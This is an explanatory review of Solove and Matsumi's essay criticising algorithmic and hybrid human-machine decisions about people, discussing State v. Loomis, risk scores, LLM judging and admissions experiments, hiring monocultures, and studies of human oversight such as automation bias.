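# "AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans": Solove and Matsumi's critique of combining human and machine judgment

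## The essay and the two arguments it opposes

Software now ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, and estimates for judges how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. People who favour using software this way tend to argue either that humans decide so badly that a machine will do better, or that humans decide better with a machine's help. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call both arguments "far too optimistic" for decisions about people.

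Daniel J. Solove is a law professor at George Washington University, best known for his books on privacy. Hideyuki Matsumi was a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel when the essay came out, and a member of the New York bar. They had already drafted a longer article, "The Prediction Society", about algorithms that forecast what people will do. The essay relies on it in places.

Solove and Matsumi wrote the eighteen-page essay for a Fordham Law Review symposium on the legal and ethical implications of ChatGPT and other new technologies, held on 3 November 2023. Its examples are mostly risk scores, rankings and admissions, with little about chatbots. A first draft is dated 16 October 2023. After the symposium, Solove announced on his blog that he and Matsumi had "significantly revised" the text after feedback, and the final version appeared in 2024 at 92 Fordham L. Rev. 1923.

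In the abstract of their draft, Solove and Matsumi (2023) opposed "a set of arguments" that share the premise that human decision-making is so flawed that augmenting or replacing it with machines will improve it. In the final version's abstract, they split the set into two arguments and named them. They also replaced a blunt sentence, "Having humans oversee machines is not a cure", with the broader claim that machine and human decision-making "are not readily compatible". Both abstracts include the observation behind the dropped sentence, that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. So the position seems much the same, but the difficulty of combining people and machines has gone from a side remark to half of the thesis.

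### Three terms

Algorithmic decision-making means using software output, such as a score, prediction or recommendation, to make or inform a decision about a person. For example, a judge sentencing a man for theft may receive a probation report that includes a recidivism risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the man is to offend again. If the judge weighs the score along with everything else when choosing the sentence, the result is a hybrid decision, one to which both a person and an algorithm have contributed. The judge is also a human in the loop, meaning someone who must review, approve or be able to change the algorithm's output before it takes effect.

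The last two terms do not always apply together. A judge who signed whatever the software proposed would still be a human in the loop but would contribute almost nothing to the decision.

### The Awful Human Argument

Solove and Matsumi summarize this argument as the claim that algorithms are superior when compared with how badly humans decide. The full argument takes about four steps.

1. People who decide about other people are biased, inconsistent and slow, and irrelevant things sway them.
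2. Algorithms lack these faults, or have them to a smaller degree.
3. The algorithm does the same job as the person it replaces.
4. So the decision will be better if the algorithm makes it.

Solove and Matsumi accept the first step but dispute part of the second, because they think bias often remains in the data. They object mainly to the third, which usually goes unstated. They write that comparing human with machine decisions is like comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

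The best case for the argument comes from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the book *Noise*. He uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments of similar cases. In a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance*, he traces it to several sources. One judge may be stricter overall than another. Two judges who are equally strict on average may still differ in which claimants they doubt, with one doubting those with depression and the other those with chronic pain. The same judge may also be harsher when tired. An asylum seeker's fate therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case and how that judge is feeling that day. An algorithm gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, so it cannot be noisy, but Sunstein adds that it can be biased or badly wrong.

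In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), which Solove and Matsumi cite, Sunstein argues that algorithms can counteract or even remove cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors where people use mental shortcuts. His most concrete evidence is about bail. In a lecture published on the Blog of the APA as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), he describes an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built using the same data a judge has at a bail hearing. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many defendants as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no change in crime. The judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to return to court, and 62.7 percent were rearrested.

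Sunstein attributes much of the gap to what he calls Current Offense Bias, in which judges treat a dangerous defendant as safe when the current charge is minor and a safe one as dangerous when the charge is serious. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that a defendant's mugshot helps predict the judge's decision, even after controlling for race, skin color and demographics, and that judges more often release people who look well groomed.

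These are large effects, and Solove and Matsumi do not refute them. But bail suits the argument better than most decisions about people do. In some American jurisdictions the judge must decide only whether the defendant will flee, which is nearly a pure prediction. Sunstein also qualifies his claim. He says that algorithms that beat people are "usually not spectacularly superior". They do better across large populations but cannot show what will happen in an individual case, and he accepts that a person with local knowledge may sometimes do better than the algorithm.

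On accuracy, Solove and Matsumi quote Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor on machine learning's "highly accurate predictions that often outperform humans". Their paper, *AI in Adjudication And Administration* (Coglianese and Ben-Dor, 2021), is mainly a survey of what American courts and agencies were using. They found no fully automated decisions in either, and the risk tools used in bail, sentencing and parole decisions were of an older kind that does not learn from data. The praise for machine learning therefore did not describe the tools judges were using at the time.

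Coglianese makes the Awful Human Argument more carefully in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai 2022), which holds that officials should ask, case by case, whether a digital algorithm will work better than the existing human process, not whether it is perfect. That seems a fair test, and it means that listing an algorithm's flaws is not enough to answer the argument. Solove and Matsumi have to reply that "better" is itself in dispute for many decisions about people, and they do. Coglianese gives this reply some support, since according to Penn Law he has warned that government by algorithm could be "less empathetic" even as it becomes more accurate.

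### The Better Together Argument

The second argument keeps the person and adds the machine.

1. Someone who decides about another person does better with more relevant information.
2. An algorithm's output is relevant information that the decider would otherwise lack.
3. The decider can give that output its proper weight, and set it aside when it is wrong.
4. So the person and the algorithm together decide better than the person alone.

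Under this argument, a person working with an algorithm should do better than the person alone, but not necessarily better than the algorithm alone. The argument depends mostly on its third step, a claim about psychology that proponents rarely defend at length.

Solove and Matsumi take their most hopeful statement of the view from law professor Orly Lobel's 2022 book *The Equality Machine*. In the passage they quote, Lobel argues that digitization, despite its risks, can and must serve fairness, inclusion and above all equality, and that AI can be "a force for debiasing" and can detect discrimination early. Software that goes through a firm's hiring records, for example, might reveal a pattern that no single manager would notice. But that software checks human decisions after they are made, whereas a score given to a judge feeds into each decision. The essay also quotes Sam Corbett-Davies,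 Sharad Goel and Sandra González-Bailón, who make the more relevant argument that well-designed algorithms can mitigate the problems of "unaided human decisions".

Sunstein speaks of "properly constructed" algorithms and concedes that others can perpetuate discrimination. Coglianese and Ben Dor say the technology's promise depends on responsible management. Solove and Matsumi disagree with these writers about how often anyone will meet such conditions. They say they "have yet to see a workable blueprint" for joining human and machine decisions, and think finding one will be immensely difficult.

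### State v. Loomis

Solove and Matsumi's main legal example of the Better Together Argument is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges on the condition that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

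The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. It draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares the defendant with a similar group, and scores three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled six years of initial confinement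 and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the court's use of the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

He first argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The court agreed that he could not see how the program weighed its inputs. But he had the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, and could argue that the result was wrong.

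He also complained that a score built on group data denied him an individualized sentence. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices accepted that this would raise a due process problem if the score determined the sentence. But they thought it helpful as one factor among several, writing that COMPAS "has the potential to provide sentencing courts with more complete information".

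Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS uses gender. The court answered that a tool that didn't use gender would misclassify both men and women, because they reoffend at different rates. It also said Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

In the essay, Solove and Matsumi report the holding as being that the algorithm merely gave the judge "more complete information". The phrase is there, and it is the first two steps of the Better Together Argument almost word for word. The opinion as a whole is warier. The justices called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence, since punishment also serves purposes, such as retribution, that have nothing to do with predicting crime. They barred judges from using scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating a score as the determinative factor in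 whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. And any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
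- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

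The court evidently expected the warnings to work, but Solove and Matsumi cite a later experiment in which the same warnings had "no significant effect".

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, concluding that the trial judge had given the COMPAS score little or no weight. The judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The court upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it. This makes the case an odd one to cite in favor of hybrid decisions, since the score did not improve the sentence either.

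Two justices wrote separately, and both touched on the argument's third step. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction assumes that judges can tell how much a score has influenced them. Justice Abrahamson pointed out that the court itself did not understand the tool. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, and they had refused a brief from Northpointe that might have explained it. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to set out a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

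Solove and Matsumi pair *Loomis* with an earlier case, the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high score on another risk questionnaire, the LSI-R, and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The state supreme court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it, and held that such instruments "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. Its reasoning is close to that in *Loomis*, which came six years later and included a list of cautions.

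### Scope and thesis

Solove and Matsumi limit their claims to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. They borrow this test from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which uses it to define the automated decisions it regulates. The test covers sentencing, hiring, lending and admissions, but not farming, manufacturing or most of what a self-driving car does. However, they extend their doubts to any system whose choices affect people and have a moral component, such as a car that must "choose" whom to hit.

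"AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans" makes two claims. The first is that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, so an algorithm should not be thought of as an unbiased version of a human decision-maker. The second is that this difference makes it hard to combine the two, whether a machine is added to a human process or a human to an automated one. This scepticism applies both to a judge who receives a risk score and to an official whom a legislature appoints to oversee an automated system, so the essay is only partly a plea for keeping humans in charge of machines.

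Solove and Matsumi acknowledge that quantification can bring insights people would otherwise miss, that automation "can help improve human decision-making", and that using algorithms more might lead to better outcomes. But they object to how widely and confidently institutions already use algorithms to make decisions about people, and they think it is "far too soon" for such widespread use.

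## How machine decisions about people differ from human ones

The Awful Human Argument works only if an algorithm does the same job as the person it replaces. Solove and Matsumi give three reasons to doubt this. Algorithms push decisions towards what can be counted. They lack the emotion and value judgment that decisions about people require. Their supporters praise them for accuracy, but accuracy is often the wrong goal or one that nobody has defined. When the paper appeared, algorithms used for such decisions typically turned answers on a form into a score. Language models can now read an application essay and write out reasons. This weakens the objection about counting and complicates the one about values, but barely affects the one about accuracy.

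### Quantification

Solove and Matsumi start from *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book by the political scientist James Scott. Scott argued that institutions make people and places "legible" by simplifying them, a "narrowing of vision" that brings a few measurable features into focus. Someone has to convert a person's life into data an algorithm can process, and this loses much information, often including the person's reasons for acting. The remaining data then gets more weight than it deserves. The essay quotes the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who warned in 1971 that "readily quantifiable variables" could dwarf those that are harder to measure.

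Their example is law school rankings. U.S. News & World Report uses a formula to give each school a single rank. Schools have attacked the formula as reductive and unfair, and some tried to boycott the rankings by withholding data. The magazine kept ranking them, with an even simpler formula. This is a good example of the appeal of numbers, but an odd one for an essay about machines, since anyone could work out such a ranking by hand. People were reducing children to IQ scores long before computers did anything similar. So the premise is about quantification in general, and algorithms matter because they make it easier and more tempting.

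The best objection is that current language models don't need numbers as input. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a tool for an undergraduate research program in which a model reads what applicants wrote and scores them for Passion, Clarity of Purpose and Resilience, with citations and a rationale. The model is therefore not confined to grades and test results. The program's coordinator then applies the usual criteria to the scores to draw up a shortlist.

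But the model still outputs a number. The program had also used numbers when human graders scored the applications and someone had to reconcile their scores. The model saves that work, but it also removes the disagreements between graders, which might have helped the coordinator see which applicants were hard to judge. The model's reliability varied between versions and with the quality of the application.

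The premise is therefore defensible only as a claim about outputs. Institutions use algorithms to compare many people quickly, which favours scores even when the evidence is prose. This is a weaker claim than the essay's, because an institution does not have to use scores. It could have the same model write an assessment and leave the comparison to a person.

### Emotion and value judgment

Solove and Matsumi take their account of emotion from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are "suffused with intelligence and discernment" and involve an awareness of value. On this view, a judge who pities a defendant may be noticing something important about the case. They accept that emotion can also make decisions worse, and the finding that judges more often release well-groomed defendants illustrates this.

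They also quote the law professor Aziz Huq, who wrote that machine decisions "are not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components". But Huq only partly supports their view. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision, found them all inadequate, and instead proposed a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

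The main example here is college admissions. The most consistent method would be to look only at grades and test scores. But a college may also want someone with a rare skill, a balanced class, and a variety of interests, and none of these aims dominates. The essay describes the ideal as some consistency with "some swerves for special cases", and argues that machines struggle when told to do inconsistent things.

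This part of the essay conflates three claims: machines do not feel, they cannot weigh values, and they should not weigh them.

Better test performance would not settle whether a machine could ever feel, because that is a question about minds. The essay assumes that no machine can. This matters to a decision only because a decider without feelings might weigh values badly, or because the person being judged might be owed a decider capable of sympathy. The claim about feeling seems to add little beyond these two concerns.

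The claim that machines cannot weigh values depends on the state of the technology, and researchers have begun to test it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken the same test decided much as the model did, and none of the prompt changes the researchers tried made the model decide like the judges.

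This seems to support Solove and Matsumi, but someone who thinks human judges are awful could cite it too, since the judges let sympathy for a defendant outweigh precedent. In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor at the university, described a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. AI models applied the rules without a mistake, while human judges disagreed with each other and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong. Posner replied that law students are just as rigid as the models and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He doubted that the models' results made them better judges.

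Models behave differently when no legal rule constrains them. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to act as admissions officers at 60 American colleges, using 30,000 synthetic applicants. Academic performance had the most influence of any applicant trait. But in the three models that admitted enough people to analyze, eligibility for a fee waiver, a sign of low income, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt left out the college's exact acceptance rate. The researchers had not asked for this preference in the prompts. Solove and Matsumi say machines have difficulty swerving in this way.

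The models were not good at making college admissions decisions, though. Mistral's model admitted more than 40 percent of applicants at colleges that accept fewer than 15 percent. Meta's Llama rejected almost everyone, but its admission rates became plausible when the researchers asked for a short justification. Asking for reasons also reversed some of the models' decisions, often in favor of weak applicants from poor backgrounds and against wealthier applicants. Nghiem and colleagues note that marking down strong applicants because they have not suffered hardship departs from real admissions guidelines.

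All of these models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so neither experiment shows the limits of current systems. Both experiments still weaken the claim that machines cannot trade one value against another. A better concern is that nobody chose the trade-off and that rewording the question may change it.

The claim that machines *should not* weigh values doesn't depend on how capable they become. The essay's clearest case is sentencing, where an algorithm can estimate the risk of reoffending but cannot settle how much that risk should count. A current model would readily produce a weight and arguments for it, but it lacks standing because no one elected or appointed it and no one can hold it responsible. Posner made a similar point about close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

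One reply is that people can choose the weights in advance and have the machine apply them. That could work for recidivism, where a legislature might set the weight by statute. It is less convincing for admissions, where officers often discover what they value in an applicant only by reading the file. Solove and Matsumi say little about standing, but it is the only one of the three arguments that can't be overcome by improving the models, so they will need it if models keep getting better.

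### Accuracy

Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, even if the court gets it wrong, but how long the sentence should be has none, or at least none that is independent of why the state punishes. As Solove and Matsumi put it, there is often no "cosmic answer key". For example, if a man has committed a grave crime but is very unlikely to commit another, someone who believes in retribution will want a long sentence, and someone who would punish only to prevent crime will want a short one. They may disagree this way even if they accept all the same facts, including his recidivism risk score.

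A defender of risk scores can fairly answer that the tool predicts only reoffending, which either happens or doesn't. But if so, an accurate score need not produce a better sentence. The essay's point is also limited, because a sentence can be wrong even when there is no single right one. A sentence that is longer because the judge was tired is wrong on any theory of punishment.

Even the prediction is hard to check. Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, the longer article behind this part of the essay, identify four problems with algorithmic predictions about people:

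- *Fossilization*: predictions draw on past data, so they reinforce past patterns, including unjust ones.
- *Unfalsifiability*: nobody can show that a prediction is false until the predicted time has passed, so the person it concerns cannot challenge it as untrue.
- *Preemptive intervention*: a decision based on the prediction can make it impossible to find out whether it would have come true.
- *Self-fulfilling prophecy*: the prediction helps to bring about what it predicts.

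Suppose an algorithm rates a defendant as likely to commit a crime if released, and the judge jails him. Nobody can tell whether the algorithm was right, because he had no opportunity to commit a crime outside. A long sentence may also leave him with fewer prospects, so that he offends again after his release and the score appears correct. The essay cites research that work and education programs in prison reduce the likelihood of reoffending by 14.8 percent, so his risk depends partly on the sentence that the score helped to determine.

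Checking is still possible. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the later records of those released are evidence of how the jailed might have behaved. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein reports an estimate based on comparisons between judges, from the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, that the strictest judges could have kept the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. But such estimates describe groups, so they don't help a man in jail prove that his own score was wrong.

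A prediction can also be right about an act but miss the person's state of mind, and a crime requires both. On his blog TeachPrivacy, Solove discusses the film *Minority Report*, in which seers foresee a killing that does take place. The man they name had decided against it, but the gun went off in a struggle.

A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, says that others had already made most of the points in the draft, but praises the way Matsumi and Solove bring them together. According to the reviewer, their proposed remedies include an expiry date for predictions and a way for people to escape the consequences of predictions that no one can verify. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), a group of computer scientists, reached a related conclusion. They examined eight uses of machine learning to make decisions by predicting people's futures, and they list the gap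 between prediction and intervention among the recurring shortcomings.

The essay finally argues that accuracy can conflict with freedom from bias. If accuracy means reflecting society, an accurate algorithm will reflect society's injustices. But when police records overstate crime in one neighbourhood, correcting them makes the predictions both fairer and more accurate. The conflict arises when the records are right and the underlying rates differ, perhaps because of past injustice.

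Solove and Matsumi cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, for the result that no algorithm can satisfy every desirable mathematical definition of fairness. In an invented example, a tool sorts defendants into high risk, of whom 60 percent reoffend, and low risk, of whom 20 percent do. These rates hold in two groups of 100 people, so a rating means the same thing in both. The tool rates 75 people in group A as high risk and 25 in group B. Of the 50 people in group A who never reoffend, it rates 30 as high risk, or 60 percent. In group B it does so for 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. Equalizing those error rates would mean giving up the equal meaning of the ratings or making the tool less accurate. A human judge who rated people as accurately as the tool would have the same problem, so it comes from prediction rather than from machines in particular.

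### Consistency and scale

Solove and Matsumi argue that algorithms make bias worse by applying it more widely and consistently than people can. They write, "If bias is inconsistent, it is not as bad as consistent bias." They add that human inconsistency may reflect a society's real ambivalence about a question.

If a qualified applicant applies to ten employers that each have a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. In the most extreme case of shared error, all ten use one algorithm that makes the same error every time, and the chance is 1 in 2. She receives five wrongful rejections on average either way, but because she needs only one job, shared errors are far more likely to leave her without one.

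Real hiring lies between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, using online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics's models recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance would produce. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which did not all use the same vendor. In that experiment, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the firms had decided independently.

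In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere they applied to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Yet every applicant in the sample would have passed at least 52 of the 495 models tested. The effect is real, but far from a 1 in 2 chance of exclusion. The study did not measure whether the games predict job performance, so some applicants rejected from every position they applied to may have been poor candidates.

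Bias also persisted, although the vendor tried to remove it from each model. Across all positions combined, selection rates looked acceptable under the usual American test, which requires each group's rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions individually, 10.62 percent of them failed the test for Black applicants.

Language models may increase the correlation. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and background suited the job. It also raised the share of applicants whom all ten rejected from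 5.6 to 17.3 percent, and made the models 3.6 percent less likely to call back older applicants. Some of this agreement presumably reflects merit, but the shared bias against older applicants does not.

It is less clear how much it helps when employers choose different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that applicants were excluded by every firm much more often when all firms used the same model than when they used different models, even ones from the same developer. But using different models cannot remove a bias that they all share.

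Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer the best objection to the whole argument. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm may be hired by another. The illustration with ten employers obscures this by assuming that more people get hired when errors are independent. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that this need not harm any particular group more than others. They add that bias in a single algorithm may be easier to find and fix than bias spread across many.

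The objection is strong for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. Courts have no fixed number of defendants they may release on bail, so a shared error there can put more people in jail. Bias is also easier to find in a single algorithm only if outsiders can examine it, which trade secrecy prevented in *Loomis*.

Sunstein instead replies that noise is itself unfair because it treats people with similar cases unequally. The inconsistency of the system as a whole does little to help someone who gets a longer sentence than a similar offender. The applicant in the illustration benefits from inconsistency because she has ten chances, but a defendant is usually sentenced once, by one judge. The essay's claim about inconsistent bias is therefore much more persuasive for hiring than for criminal sentencing, which it discusses at greater length.

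## What happens when people and algorithms decide together

The Better Together Argument works only if people use an algorithm's output well, and Solove and Matsumi think people often use it badly. They quote Crootof, Kaminski and Price's warning in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a hybrid system could "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds". People might slow the algorithm down, or their bias might make its decisions less consistent. The algorithm's speed and rigidity might also keep people from making informed decisions that fit the case.

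### How joint decisions go wrong

The best-known mechanism in the essay is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead someone to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The worry is older than modern AI. Solove and Matsumi quote a 1968 California court opinion that called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and warned that it must not cast a spell over whoever decides the facts. They add that a score looks objective partly because it hides the people who chose its data, goals and tests.

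Someone who does not simply accept an algorithm's score may still give too much weight to what it measures. A judge who sees a recidivism risk score, even a correct one, may think more about risk and less about what the offender deserves.

People also face outside pressure to follow the algorithm. Solove and Matsumi expect that departing from it will attract suspicion, require a lot of justification and take "much effort and moxie". Some agencies create this pressure on purpose by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Automation can also weaken people's sense of control and moral responsibility, so the person who signs a decision may not feel that it is theirs.

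Better training or design might reduce all of these problems, but probably not the conflict between rules and discretion. Institutions want algorithms to apply the same rule to everyone and people to make exceptions. Telling an official to use both the algorithm and their own judgment doesn't help when the two disagree, because overriding the algorithm gives up some consistency and following it gives up some discretion.

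Crootof and her co-authors call the usual policy response "slap a human in it". They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person who is supposed to do it well. The combined system then has problems that neither the person nor the algorithm has alone. Crootof and her co-authors take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision, but they want regulators to design rules for the whole system, as regulators already do for railroads and nuclear reactors.

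### The evidence behind the essay

Much of this part of the essay comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

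He then concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

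Green also cites evidence that people don't always defer to algorithms. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green therefore claims that people are poor at telling when to follow an algorithm, which is a broader claim than automation bias and easier to defend. He did not pool the studies, however, so we can't tell from his review how large the problem is.

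Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, which upheld a sentence that the score had not changed. He argues that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need experimental evidence that they could. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Some uses would be banned. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, a person would decide alone by default. His proposal is much more specific than the essay, which mostly calls for further study.

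The essay's other main evidence concerns the cautions that *Loomis* requires with every COMPAS score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested these on 878 American laypeople who had served on juries. Participants considered 50 real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had later reoffended. According to Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling them how inaccurate the machine was.

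Engel and Grgić-Hlača had to combine striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers before people followed the advice less. This backfired, because participants became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

The result suggests that the Wisconsin court's warnings may not change judges' decisions. But the participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas the warnings were written for sentencing. The essay correctly reports that the warnings had no significant effect on decisions, but it omits that they changed what participants believed about the risk.

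### Better than whom?

In a later study, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different kinds of task, they expressed the differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g.

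| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 |
| The same, where humans alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat humans alone | −0.54 |

The first two rows are consistent because they use different baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55 percent of cases right, an AI alone got 73 percent, and the two together got 69 percent. The combination did much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In the same experiment, people also classified pictures of birds. They got 81 percent right alone, the AI got 73 percent, and together they got 90 percent.

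The reviews went badly because people did not choose well enough between their own judgment and the AI's. Suppose the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 reviews, both would be right about 40 times and both wrong about 12 times. They would disagree on the other 48, with the AI right in 33 and the person in 15. The person could match the AI's 73 percent by always deferring to it, which would settle 33 of the 48 disagreements correctly. A joint score of 69 percent means settling about 29 correctly. That is better than chance but worse than always deferring, so the person's interventions lower accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

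The gain on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The gap between creation and decision tasks, however, was statistically significant. Explanations and confidence levels, which designers often add to help people judge an AI's advice, made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, nearly all of which left the final choice to the person. The experiments also predate most of today's language models.

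The pooled evidence supports the Better Together Argument, which Solove and Matsumi oppose, at least for the tasks that researchers chose to test. The argument is only that people decide better with algorithms than without them. The loss of 0.23 counts only against the stronger claim that the combination outperforms both people alone and algorithms alone.

The right baseline depends on what would happen otherwise. If the law bars machines from sentencing people, the useful comparison is with a judge working alone. If an agency already has an accurate automated system and a legislature wants to add a human reviewer, the comparison should be with the system alone, and the reviewer may well make the results less accurate.

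Medicine shows how much the choice matters as AI improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would make the model seem to have little to offer.

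### Doctors and failing machines

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, that tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

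Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Green had listed this technique, called cognitive forcing, among the promising ways to improve oversight. It did not help here, and in the last stage that group did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52 percent versus 65 percent).

These results are poor for anyone who relies on a doctor to catch a faulty AI, but they do not show blind deference. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, and the physicians still answered correctly more than half the time. Neely also notes that 38 percent of the physicians were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do.

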